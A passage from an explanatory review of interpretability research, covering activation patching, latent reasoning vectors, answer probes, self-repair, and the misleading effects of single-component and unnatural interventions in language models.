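| Number outside a calculation | 18 in "answer: 18" | 32.3% | 17.6% |
| Other | "the", "for" | 30.5% | 34.5% |
| Result | 13 in "16 − 3 = 13" | 19.2% | 11.9% |
| Operator | "−" | 18.7% | 21.5% |
| Unit | "eggs" | 18.5% | 21.3% |
| Quantity | 3 in "3 eggs" | 17.8% | 14.3% |
| Equals sign | "=" | 17.2% | 20.3% |
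| Punctuation | ":" | 16.1% | 22.0% |
| Step marker | "Step 1" | 13.4% | 18.4% |
| Operand | 16 in "16 − 3 = 13" | 13.2% | 11.5% |

Verbs and names helped most, while the tokens expected to hold a partial sum helped among the least. Early tokens also helped more than late ones. In Llama, the success rate was 33.6 per cent for tokens in the first quarter of the reasoning and 22.0 per cent for those in the last.

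Part of the explanation is that after the patch the model often began to reason in writing, despite the instruction to give only a number. Llama was right in 62.5 per cent of cases when it wrote out a full solution, but in 10.8 per cent when it gave only a number, hardly more than without a patch. Patches from verbs produced a full solution in 30.4 per cent of cases, whereas patches from numbers mostly produced another number.

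Mehrafarin and colleagues conclude that the states contain information that helps to solve the problem. But many of the patches may only have switched the model back to writing out its steps, which then led it to the solution. This would explain why early tokens work so well even though few results exist at that stage. States from the reasoning on a different problem would be a good control. If they worked equally well, the patch would be transferring a way of responding rather than a partial result.

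The result tokens could hold intermediate results and still have a low rate, because a state that contains only the 13 from "16 − 3 = 13" can't produce the right answer if the problem has further steps.

In Llama, at least one patch led to the right answer for 99.5 per cent of the problems, including most of those where the written reasoning had failed. Each problem allowed a very large number of attempts, which makes this figure less impressive than it looks. In a sample of 100 problems, about 65,000 patches succeeded, or 650 per problem. When Mehrafarin and colleagues replaced the states in these patches with random vectors of the same length, 20.7 per cent still succeeded, an average of about 135 per problem. The drop from 100 to 20.7 per cent does show that most of the successful patches depend on the content of the state.

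### Reasoning in vectors

Some models are trained to reason without writing out their steps. In Coconut, the model's final state at one step, a vector, replaces a word as the input for the next step. CODI also produces a fixed number of these vectors, between a start marker and an end marker. It learns by matching its state just before the answer to the state of a version that writes out its steps. Because there is no written reasoning to read or edit, researchers have to intervene on the vectors to find out what they carry.

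Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, trained a small three-layer CODI model with six vectors on problems with a known intermediate result. The model gets three numbers and has to compute:

s₂ = x₁ × x₂ + 1 (mod 50)

s₃ = s₂ × x₃ + 1 (mod 50)

For the inputs 4, 7 and 3, s₂ is 29 and the answer is 38 (88 minus 50). In a donor run with the inputs 5, 2 and 3, s₂ is 11 and the answer is 34. The last input is the same in both runs, so a patch that transfers s₂ from the donor run should change the answer from 38 to 34.

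They swapped states in this way at one position at a time. In a separate experiment, they used attention knockout to stop the answer position from reading all but one of the eight positions between the problem and the answer:

| Position | Swap gives the donor's answer | Accuracy when the answer position can read only this one |
|---|---|---|
| Start marker | 90.1% | 4.9% |
| Vector 1 | 80.1% | 87% |
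| Vector 2 | 71.5% | 97% |
| Vector 3 | – | 94% |
| Vector 4 | – | 80% |
| Vector 5 | 0.5% | 47% |
| Vector 6 | 0% | 28% |
| End marker | 0% | 4% |

(Liang and Pan give no rate for the donor's answer at vectors 3 and 4, but swaps at vector 3 affected about half of the answers.)

The early swaps clearly move something the model uses. This could be a finished answer, since the donor's answer and the predicted answer are the same number, but another experiment makes that unlikely. Liang and Pan changed x₃ and then restored any of the six vectors from the clean run. If a vector contained the finished answer, restoring it should have brought back the right answer, but this never happened. The answer position seems to take x₃ directly from the problem and combine it with s₂ at the end. The vectors could still carry x₁ and x₂ separately, though a probe could read s₂ from all six.

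In the table, swapping vector 5 has almost no effect, yet the model can solve nearly half of the problems from that vector alone. Both results make sense if several vectors hold copies of s₂. Swapping the fifth leaves the first four intact, and the model reads those at the answer position. Swapping the start marker or the first vector also changes the vectors that the model computes afterwards. The 0.5 per cent for vector 5 therefore shows that the model does not normally depend on that vector, even though it may hold s₂.

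The model does not go through every step of longer problems in this way. With four or more steps, probes found only the last one or two intermediate results in the vectors. Liang and Pan attribute this to multiplication modulo 50, which can erase the differences between earlier results. Multiplying by 10, for example, gives the same result for 3, 8 and 13, so the model no longer needs to distinguish them. Of the 49 possible multipliers, 29 lose information like this, so a model can often ignore the early steps. When the modulus was a prime number such as 41, for which no multiplier loses information, accuracy dropped sharply and the intermediate results could no longer be read from the vectors.

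Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, reach a much more sceptical conclusion about Coconut. They trained four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to reason either in words or in five vectors. Then they exchanged the reasoning at random between questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge:

| Model | Words: accuracy before and after | Words: answers changed | Vectors: accuracy before and after | Vectors: answers changed |
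|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8% → 43.4% | 52.8% | 60.9% → 61.0% | 17.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.2% → 25.3% | 73.1% | 39.7% → 40.6% | 7.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2% → 37.3% | 62.3% | 71.3% → 69.9% | 11.4% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5% → 23.7% | 74.9% | 74.4% → 71.0% | 23.1% |

The written reasoning had a large indirect effect, although some of that effect may come from the model copying an answer stated in the swapped text. The vectors had little effect, and Zhang and colleagues describe them as placeholders.

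The choice of task limits this conclusion. The models learned to reason in vectors on ProntoQA, a set of logic problems, but the swaps used MMLU, where many questions need only a fact, not an intermediate result. If a model has no intermediate result to store, swapping the vectors should change little. By contrast, a model cannot reliably solve Liang and Pan's problems without information about both x₁ and x₂.

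Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, tested Coconut and CODI by setting one vector at a time to zero and counting how often the answer changed. On GSM8K, 10 to 20 per cent of answers or more changed in several models, while on common-sense questions the share mostly stayed below 10 per cent. Fewer answers changed in larger models. Removing a single vector underestimates the importance of the whole set if the others hold copies, as they seem to in Liang and Pan's model.

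Li and colleagues also measured how changing one step affects later ones. In written reasoning, each step mainly influenced the next. When the reasoning was done in vectors, a step's influence often skipped steps, and in Coconut it tended to go straight from an early step to the last. Even where the vectors matter, they don't necessarily correspond to the lines of a written solution.

### The next mention and the final answer

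If a model settles on its answer early, the rest of its reasoning can't do much to determine it. Several studies have looked for this by training probes to read the final answer from states in the middle of the reasoning. But the reasoning often mentions several candidate answers, and just before a model writes "Bob", its state has to contain the information needed to produce "Bob", whether or not Bob is the final answer.

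Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, separated the two by training one probe for the next candidate mentioned and another for the final answer. They tested both on the state just before the model first named a wrong candidate, using artificial puzzles that the models solved correctly:

| Model | Next mention (chance) | Final answer (chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 96.6% (23.4%) | 22.1% (18.6%) |
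| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.7% (24.4%) | 24.0% (19.2%) |

At these positions, the probes could decode what the model was about to write but almost nothing about its eventual answer. In Qwen3.5-4B, the final answer could be decoded only shortly before the model wrote it in its conclusion. The probe was right in 18.2 per cent of cases sixteen tokens before the answer and in 85.7 per cent one token before it.

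The order reversed when Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU with a different probe. Probe accuracy exceeded its baseline by 62.8 percentage points for the final answer and by 23.0 for the next mention. The probe could read the final answer even before the model had mentioned any option, so an early decision is plausible here. The model, task, positions and probe all differ between the two experiments, so the cause of the reversal is unknown. An attempt to vary model and task separately failed because the probes for the next mention did not train reliably on the puzzles.

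Han and colleagues also tried to change Qwen3.5-4B's choice by pushing its states along the direction their probe associated with another candidate. They first checked the method at the point where the model writes its answer, where a working intervention should have an obvious effect. Steering there changed none of 400 answers, so they did not treat the steering results as evidence either way.

Han and colleagues then replaced the whole state before one candidate's name with the state before another's. The next name changed to the other candidate's in 70.0 per cent of cases, compared with 8.6 per cent when the replacement state came from a random position. The final answer changed in only 0.5 per cent of cases, compared with 0.3 per cent without any replacement. The change in the next name is unsurprising, because a state just before a name has to determine that name. The small effect on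 the final answer suggests that the model can name a different candidate along the way and still reach the same answer. But they planned this test only after the steering had failed and set no limit in advance for what would count as no effect, so they treat it as exploratory.

Han and colleagues' main analysis covers only correct responses in which a wrong candidate appears before the right one. The four models they study have 4 to 8 billion parameters, and three are Qwen models or derived from them. They state that, without an intervention that passes its own check, their work does not show whether the next mention causes the decision.

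## When does one component's measured effect mislead?

Swapping the fifth reasoning vector in Liang and Pan's model had almost no effect, probably because other vectors held copies of the same result. Any patch of a single component can mislead in this way, because the parts of the model that don't depend on that component still follow the original input, and the measured effect depends on what they do.

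### Redundancy and joint need

Suppose two components, A and B, both carry information about the 5 in "(2+3)×4". The score is 1 if the model gives the right answer and 0 if it doesn't. The model may need both components, or either may be enough:

| A | B | Score if both are needed | Score if either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| corrupted | corrupted | 0 | 0 |
| clean | corrupted | 0 | 1 |
| corrupted | clean | 0 | 1 |
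| clean | clean | 1 | 1 |

Restoring one component at a time, starting with both corrupted, identifies both components if either is enough, but neither if the model needs both. Corrupting one at a time, starting with both intact, identifies both if the model needs both, but neither if either is enough. Heimersheim and Nanda expect the model to need both components where a later head depends on an earlier one, and either to be enough where backup heads work in parallel.

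*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) adds a case in which the contributions add up, so both directions find them. It also notes that most automated circuit-finding methods rely on corruption, so they can't fully recover redundant parts.

Patching in both directions is therefore safer, but it can still miss components. If the model needs any two of three copies of a result, restoring one copy does not bring back the answer, and corrupting one leaves two intact. All three copies then seem irrelevant in both tests.

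### Models that compensate for a missing part

In the table, B does the same thing whether or not A is intact. In a language model, however, later components can change what they do when an earlier one is missing. Researchers call this self-repair, and the backup heads in the indirect-object circuit were an early example.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured self-repair in a model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. They compared two measures of a layer's importance. The first, its direct contribution, is how much its output raises the logit of the model's preferred next token before any later layer responds. The second is how much that logit drops when they replace the layer's output with outputs from other prompts. For most layers and prompts, the drop was smaller than the direct contribution. It should have been at least as large, because later layers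 may also depend on the missing output.

They then removed one attention layer at a time and measured how the direct contributions of the later layers changed. In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more. Some late MLPs normally lower the score of the leading token, and after the removal they lowered it less. Over 1,209 factual prompts, these two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit at middle layers. The compensation tracked the lost contribution most closely at layer 23, where a linear fit explained 92 per cent of the variance.

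Because of self-repair, a layer that contributes 1 point may appear to contribute only 0.3. Heimersheim and Nanda note that 0.3 is usually still large enough to detect, so self-repair of this size distorts a component's measured importance more often than it hides the component altogether.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked at single attention heads on ordinary text instead of factual prompts. They define the compensation as:

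self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct contribution

If a head contributes 0.5 to a logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair on average. But the amount for a single head varied widely from token to token, and sometimes it exceeded the lost contribution, so the model did better without the head. Because of this variation, no fixed correction factor could recover a head's true importance from such measurements.

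### Possible causes of self-repair

Wang and colleagues suspected that self-repair came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. The model in *The Hydra Effect* was trained without dropout and still showed self-repair, so dropout isn't required. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that ordinary training may occasionally break components by accident, which would also reward robustness.

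Part of the effect is a by-product of arithmetic. Before a transformer computes its scores, it divides the final state by a number proportional to the state's length. A head that helps the right answer often writes in roughly the same direction as other components, so removing it makes the state shorter. The model then divides by a smaller number, which amplifies everything that remains. For a head in the last layer with nothing after it, Rushing and Nanda derive:

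change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct contribution

S is the divisor before the head is removed, and S′ is the divisor after. If the logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31, so the rescaling alone offsets more than a third of the 0.5 loss. On average, rescaling compensated for around 30 per cent of a head's contribution in many layers. Rushing and Nanda had to cap each token's figure between 0 and 100 per cent to get a usable average, and they treat that average as a rough indication.

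Suppression explains another part of the gap between a head's direct contribution and the effect of removing it. If a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x, removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. A few neurons often account for much of this effect. In Llama-7B, the most important of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP made up for at least a tenth of one head's contribution in over 40 per cent of the cases studied. The neurons responsible vary with the text.

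Rushing and Nanda also discuss a more general idea, the iterative inference hypothesis, in which each layer updates the current state to improve a draft of the answer. Under this hypothesis, several heads could make the same improvement, and once one has made it, the later ones do less. If a researcher removes that head, a later head makes the improvement instead. In support, they found heads whose contribution shrinks when their own output is added to their input. But induction heads and heads that read the previous token don't seem to have such replacements.

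These explanations differ over whether other components take over when one is removed. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that the opposition is already present in the undamaged model, and that the seven heads in the indirect-object circuit that fit its account are all counterweights. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports signs of both processes in Pythia-410M. As the researchers removed ten retrieval heads one by one, suppression by later heads fell almost to zero, while the net contribution of backup heads grew. Cutting only the direct connections from the retrieval heads to the backup heads did not produce this growth, so the backup heads don't simply respond to a missing direct input.

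Components also often oppose each other when nobody intervenes. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers write to the same state. In five of seven model families, each layer partly reversed the previous layer's contribution, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (−1 would mean exactly opposite directions). Changing the strength of one layer's contribution changed how strongly the next layer corrected it.

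These corrections were most frequent at numbers, punctuation and line breaks. In Llama 3.1 8B, line breaks averaged 12.4 corrections, compared with 7.6 for the word "sustainability". Models seem to store intermediate results at these kinds of tokens, so a component's output there may overstate what later layers receive. GPT-2 does not show this pattern, so the pattern can't explain self-repair in the indirect-object circuit.

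### Why every component has a bypass

Even without self-repair, the effect "through" a component has no single value. Vaidyanathan and colleagues explain this using a term from the theory of path-specific effects, the "recanting witness", which is a variable that influences the outcome both through the path under study and by another route. To isolate the path, a researcher would have to give this variable its clean value on one route and its corrupted value on the other.

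In a transformer, the state below a component is a recanting witness because it both feeds the component and bypasses it. To isolate the component's effect, its input must look clean while the state that bypasses it stays corrupted. This problem applies to every head and MLP, because each adds its output to the state instead of replacing it.

In medicine, a recanting witness generally makes a path's effect impossible to estimate from data. In a transformer, researchers can compute the effect because a patch can supply the clean output directly. But they must still choose whether the bypass is corrupted, which gives the pure indirect effect, or clean, which gives the total indirect effect.

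The difference between the two has an upper limit. With the symbols of the interaction formula given earlier, it is:

|interaction| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ × ‖δ_B‖ × max ‖∇²Ψ‖

The first two factors are the sizes of the changes in the component's output and in its bypass. The last factor is the greatest curvature of Ψ, the score as a function of the state, in the region between the four runs. Halving both changes cuts the limit on the interaction to at most a quarter. If the changes are large, the interaction may be large, but it need not be.

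The choice of corrupted text matters. On the singular and plural task, the rankings of heads by restoring and by corrupting correlated at 0.996, but in the worst case Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured, the correlation was only 0.10.

### Heads that look important in only one direction

The indirect-object experiment on GPT-2 small used 1,000 pairs of clean and corrupted sentences. Each corrupted sentence had the same form as the clean one but contained three unrelated names, so no name was repeated. The table gives the average effects of six heads on the logit difference, with their ranks among all 144 heads. L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9, counting from 0.

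| Head | Role | Pure indirect effect (rank) | Interaction | Total indirect effect (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 (1) | −2.281 | 0.294 (12) |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 (2) | −1.558 | −0.473 (142) |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | 1.236 | 1.214 (1) |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 (19) | 1.062 | 1.082 (2) |
| L4H11 | Previous token | 0.001 (62) | 0.451 | 0.451 (7) |
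| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 (144) | 0.365 | −1.249 (144) |

Restoring L9H9 improves performance more than restoring any other head, but corrupting it lowers performance by only 0.294, because most of its effect disappears when the rest of the model is clean. Corrupting L9H6, a name mover, is even more misleading because it improves the model's performance. A researcher who only corrupted heads would conclude that L9H6 hurts performance on the task.

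L8H6 shows the reverse. It has the largest effect of any head in a clean run, but restoring it in a corrupted run does nothing useful, because it steers the name movers away from a repeated name and the corrupted text has none. The induction head L5H5 and the previous-token head L4H11, which help supply the signal L8H6 depends on, follow the same pattern.

Neither ranking is complete. The ranking by total indirect effect puts all nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads in the top 26, while the ranking by pure indirect effect leaves out all of them except L5H5. But four backup heads that resemble name movers rank between 4 and 12 by pure indirect effect and between 15 and 128 by total indirect effect.

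Choosing a corruption with less interaction doesn't solve this problem. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues swapped tokens for similar ones, the two rankings nearly matched, but none of the four induction heads ranked in the top 26 by total indirect effect. The rankings agreed because this corruption no longer revealed what these heads do.

The effects also vary widely between sentences. For 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, the standard deviation of the pure indirect effect was larger than its average. With 1,000 pairs, the averages are precise, but they are a poor guide to how a head behaves on one particular sentence.

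### Interactions between pairs

The interaction in the table relates one head to the whole rest of the model. To find out which other parts are responsible, a researcher has to corrupt two parts together:

cross-interaction = effect of corrupting both − sum of the effects of corrupting each alone

For the redundant pair in the truth table, this is 1 − (0 + 0) = 1. For the pair the model needs jointly, it is 1 − (1 + 1) = −1. These signs are the opposite of those for the interaction in the four-run table, where redundancy is negative.

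Vaidyanathan and colleagues paired every S-inhibition head with every duplicate-token, induction and previous-token head. All 36 pairs had a negative cross-interaction, as expected if the S-inhibition heads depend on the others for their signal. Once one part of such a chain has been corrupted, corrupting another does less additional damage.

The backup heads were more varied. Corrupting L10H2 reduced performance by 0.05 on its own, but by 0.31 when the name movers were already corrupted, so it does act as a backup. L11H2 normally harms performance, but it helped once the name movers were corrupted. However, three of the four heads that resemble name movers had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were corrupted. Their interaction with the rest of the model is negative, which suggests that they are redundant with other components, but apparently not with the name movers.

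Redundancy also occurs between MLPs. GPT-2 small can complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Removing MLP 1 lowered its preference for later years by 0.374 points, and removing MLP 2 lowered it by 0.517. Removing both lowered it by 1.107, about a quarter more than the sum of the separate effects, so testing one MLP at a time understates their combined effect.

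### Removing 26 heads or all 144

Researchers usually check a circuit by its faithfulness, which is how well the model performs when only the circuit is intact. We can also ask what happens when the circuit is missing. Vaidyanathan and colleagues did both, replacing heads' outputs with those from the corrupted sentence:

| Heads corrupted | Drop in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The 118 heads outside the circuit | 1.44 |
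| The 26 heads of the circuit | 4.75 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

Corrupting only the circuit's heads does more damage than corrupting every head. This held in 860 of the 1,000 pairs, so a few extreme sentences don't explain it.

The drop of 3.68 for all heads must equal the total effect. The last word is the same in both sentences, so once all the heads' outputs come from the corrupted run, the state at the last position is the same as in that run. The model's output then no longer depends on the names in the clean sentence. Corrupting only the circuit causes a drop about one point larger, shifting the output further towards the wrong name.

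That push must come from the heads outside the circuit. Corrupting them lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, so they help, but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is already corrupt, so there they do harm. This may be because these heads still process the clean sentence, in which "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, and nothing now steers the model away from the repeated name.

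Single-head scores could not have predicted this, because a researcher scoring one head leaves the other 143 clean. The scores therefore can't show how the heads outside the circuit act without it. Even within the circuit, the total indirect effects of the 26 heads add up to 5.66, while corrupting the heads together has an effect of 4.75.

A circuit's faithfulness score also depends on the method used to remove the other heads, because their contribution varies with what replaces their outputs. By the figures in the table, the intact circuit alone preserves about 61 per cent of the total effect, well below the 87 per cent that Wang and colleagues measured by replacing the other heads' outputs with averages.

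### Using the interaction to trace stored results

Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend reporting the interaction as a diagnostic rather than trying to eliminate it. It costs little, since a researcher who has already restored a component needs only one more patched run to corrupt it. For a token that may store an intermediate result, the two effects suggest what to test next:

| Restoring | Corrupting | Possible explanation | Next experiment |
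|---|---|---|---|
| Large effect | Small effect | Another token has a copy, or later parts compensate | Corrupt this token and the suspected copies together |
| Small effect | Large effect | The result is useful only with another part, such as a matching address | Restore both parts together |
| Large effect | Large effect | Much of the information passes through this token | Swap in a new value to find out what it holds |
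| Small effect | Small effect | The model doesn't use this token, or several parts share the job | Patch larger groups |

In "(2+3)×4", the model may store the sum, 5, at the closing bracket and copy it to the multiplication sign. Corrupting the bracket's state then has little effect because the copy remains. An interchange intervention can fail for the same reason. If a researcher replaces the 5 at the bracket with a 7, the multiplication sign still holds a 5, and the answer could stay at 20 instead of changing to 28. Swapping the states at both tokens at once would remove the conflict.

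A large effect can mislead too. Corrupting head L8H6 does more damage than corrupting any other head, but it carries a pointer, not the name "Mary". Similarly, a token may hold only the address of a result stored elsewhere, even if corrupting that token has a large effect.

An interaction near zero doesn't rule out these problems. L11H2 has an interaction of only 0.002, yet it switches from harming the task to helping it when the name movers are corrupt. The interaction compares a fully clean model with a fully corrupted one, and the head can behave differently when only the name movers are corrupt.

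To rule out all such cases, a researcher would have to test every combination on many sentences. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 groups of three. The 26 heads of the indirect-object circuit alone form about 67 million groups. Larger models have far more heads, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues consider an exhaustive search infeasible.

They suggest using the interactions to sort components into groups with similar roles and then testing the groups. Wang and colleagues' seven groups have only 128 combinations. Grouping works well if the groups are distinct, as they largely are in this circuit, but they may be less distinct in other models and tasks.

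Researchers can also start from components already known to matter. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) removes the three name movers, then ranks the other 141 heads by how much their effects grow. A randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent when the name movers are intact (chance is 50 per cent). The search needs only one extra round of patches, but it can find backups only for components that researchers have already identified.

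## What must hold for a patched state to stand for a real one?

Medical researchers studying the drug and the aspirin must account for hidden causes. Patients in poor health may take more aspirin and also recover more slowly, which would make aspirin look harmful even if it isn't. This confounding largely disappears in a language model, because the researcher chooses both inputs, leaves the weights unchanged and sets the mediator directly. The researcher can also run the combination Y(a, M(a')) instead of estimating it, so the untestable assumption about hypothetical worlds is no longer needed.

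The choice of prompts can reintroduce confounding. If longer lists always contain more apples, a patch between two lists transfers information about length along with the count. A patched run may also be unnatural, unlike a patient who takes the drug without aspirin. Inserting a state from one text into a run on another may give the later layers a combination they never otherwise receive, and they may not respond as they normally do.

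### States the model could produce

Suppose one number in an attention head's output is 11 when "John" is the repeated name and 9 when it is "Mary". To find out whether this difference matters in a sentence about John, a researcher can replace the 11 in four ways:

| Replacement | New value | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Removes what the head writes for every name, as well as the difference between names |
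| Average over many sentences | 10 | No sentence may produce this value |
| Value from a run with noise added to the name's embedding | Unpredictable | The noise may disrupt other parts of the calculation |
| Value from a matched sentence about Mary | 9 | Reveals only what differs between the two sentences |

Vaidyanathan and colleagues avoided patching in average states because they measure effects by comparing runs on two real inputs, and an average state comes from neither run. An average can still be a reasonable choice if it is taken over inputs similar to the one under study, as in the arithmetic experiments of Mamidanna and colleagues.

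Zhang and Nanda compared added noise with matched prompts on 145 pairs of factual prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". In GPT-2 XL, they restored the outputs of five neighbouring MLP layers at the last token of the subject. With noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16, much as in the maps of Meng and colleagues, but with matched prompts the peak almost vanished. Across several window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with matched prompts. For some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, however, matched prompts gave a stronger peak than noise.

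The sentences about Mary and John may help explain the difference. In the clean runs, the name movers gave "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.58. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", these heads still worked but attended to "John" instead. When they added noise to the second "John", the heads split their attention between "Mary" (0.26) and "John" (0.21). Restoring the values of the S-inhibition heads then gave a normalised score of only 0.49, compared with 1.04 for the matched sentences. The noise apparently damaged more than the information about the repeated name.

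Noise also made a head in the lowest layer appear harmful, although that head normally helps by signalling that "John" is repeated. The head receives the noisy embedding directly, and it largely stopped attending to the first "John". Zhang and Nanda recommend using matched inputs wherever possible, and noise when no suitable words exist.

### Natural parts in unnatural combinations

Even a matched input can lead to an unnatural state if the researcher copies only part of a state. Grant, Han and colleagues give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a model's natural states fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin, the donor is (1, 0) and the recipient is (0, 1). Taking the first number from the donor and the second from the recipient gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc because it is 1.41 from the origin. They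 prove that some donor and recipient will produce such an unnatural state for almost any shape, except a box whose sides line up with the patched coordinates.

They also found that three common methods produced unnatural states in practice. The first adds an average difference between states, as Feng and Steinhardt did to exchange labels. The second rebuilds states from their features with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to find those features. The third is Boundless DAS. In each case, the patched states were further from the natural ones than natural states were from each other. Grant and colleagues stress that this doesn't make the original conclusions wrong.

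Some departures from the states a model normally produces are harmless. If the later layers don't use a direction, moving a state along it doesn't change what they compute. They may also use only the sign of a number, so a 3 from a donor has the same effect as a 5, even if that 3 never normally occurs with the rest of the recipient's state.

An example of the harmful kind is a small network that sorts states of four numbers into classes A and B. It has three units:

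unit 1 = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

unit 2 = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

unit 3 = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

If the three units sum to more than 0, the answer is A. Each class has two natural states. To turn a B into an A, a researcher adds the difference between the average A state and the average B state, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5):

| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
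| A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B after the patch: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B after the patch: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Average of the two A states: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both patched states give the answer A, but the first does so only through unit 3, which none of the natural states activates. The researcher would have found a route that the network never uses. Moving the first patched state to the nearest mixture of natural A states, which is the average in the last row, removes the effect. The example therefore also shows that a network need not treat the average of two A states as an A.

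An unnatural state can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extended the network with a third class, C, and a signal from the context. The patched state still gave A when the signal was below 0.75, but gave C above that. Natural states never give C when the signal is below 1. A researcher who tested only signals below 0.75 would have missed this difference.

Their remedy is to keep the patched states close to natural ones during the search for directions. If a swap should produce a sum of 7 and a multiplier of 4, for example, the researcher collects natural states from problems that already have these values, such as (1+6)×4 and (3+4)×4, and averages them. The search then receives a penalty for the distance between the patched state h and this average, h*:

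penalty = ½ × ‖h − h*‖² − ½ × cosine similarity of h and h*

In a language model with 7 billion parameters, giving this penalty a small weight brought the patched states closer to the natural ones without lowering interchange accuracy. In an artificial task with ten classes, a version of the penalty that covers only the relevant directions reduced a measure of the distance between patched and natural states from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy stayed above 99 per cent. The directions found with this version also worked better on groups of classes left out of the search.

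The penalty applies to harmless and harmful departures alike, and Grant and colleagues tested the second version only in simple artificial settings. They point out that staying closer to natural states reduces the risk of activating an unused route but doesn't rule it out. The target is also an average, which may be unnatural. They therefore recommend reporting how far the patched states depart from natural ones and testing the patch in different contexts.

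### What the corrupted input changes

Whether patching a token's state has an effect depends on the choice of corrupted prompt. Suppose the clean prompt is again "(2+3)×4=". If the corrupted prompt is "(2+1)×4=", which changes the sum, restoring the state at the closing bracket may bring back most of the answer. If it is "(2+3)×6=", which changes only the multiplier, the same patch has no effect, because the bracket comes before the multiplier and its state is identical in both runs. Patching tests only which states carry the value that differs between the prompts, so the bracket could be essential to the calculation even when patching it has no effect.

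Even the first pair changes one of the operands and the final answer as well as the sum. To study the sum alone, a researcher needs further pairs in which the operands change but the result stays the same, such as the controls of Stolfo and colleagues.

Zhang and Nanda saw how much the contrast matters when they looked for the name movers in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to":

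| Corrupted beginning | What it changes | Name movers found |
|---|---|---|
| "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave" | Which of the two names is repeated | 1 of 3 |
| "When Anna and Paul went to the store, John gave" | The names in the first clause | 3 of 3 with almost every technique |

A researcher who used only the first contrast could conclude that two of the name movers don't matter. Zhang and Nanda suggest corrupting different tokens in turn, because each choice traces different information. Making the two prompts more similar isn't always better. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues used similar sentences, the induction heads didn't stand out in their rankings.

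The corrupted prompt also limits what the score can detect. If it contains three unrelated names, for example, the probability of the original answer is only 0.0005. A head that lowers the score of "Mary" can't reduce this probability much further, so the two negative name movers stood out only when Zhang and Nanda measured the logit difference instead of the probability.

Tokens in the two prompts also need to line up. If the tokenizer splits a new name into two tokens where the original name was one, every later token moves one place to the right, and a patch at the tenth position may put a comma's state where a verb's should be. The simplest remedy is to choose words with the same number of tokens. Otherwise, the researcher has to match tokens by their role in the sentence, and the two states may still differ because of their positions.

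### A direction the model does not use

Patching only one direction in a state can change the answer as predicted even when the model doesn't use that direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains how.

Imagine two neurons. The first is 1 in the donor and −1 in the recipient, but no later layer reads it. The second is 0 in both runs, although the later layers would change the answer if it rose to 1. Swapping the first neuron does nothing because nothing reads it. Swapping the second does nothing because its value is the same in both runs. But if the researcher swaps the values along the diagonal between the two neurons, the result is different:

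donor − recipient = (1, 0) − (−1, 0) = (2, 0)

part of this difference along the diagonal = (1, 1)

patched state = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The second neuron is now 1, so the answer changes. The diagonal combines a neuron that varies but has no effect with one that could have an effect but never varies. Makelov and colleagues call the second neuron a dormant pathway and the apparent success an "interpretability illusion". DAS is prone to finding such directions because it searches for any direction that produces the predicted answer.

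In GPT-2 small, each MLP has 3,072 hidden neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the state. At least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activity therefore have no effect on the output.

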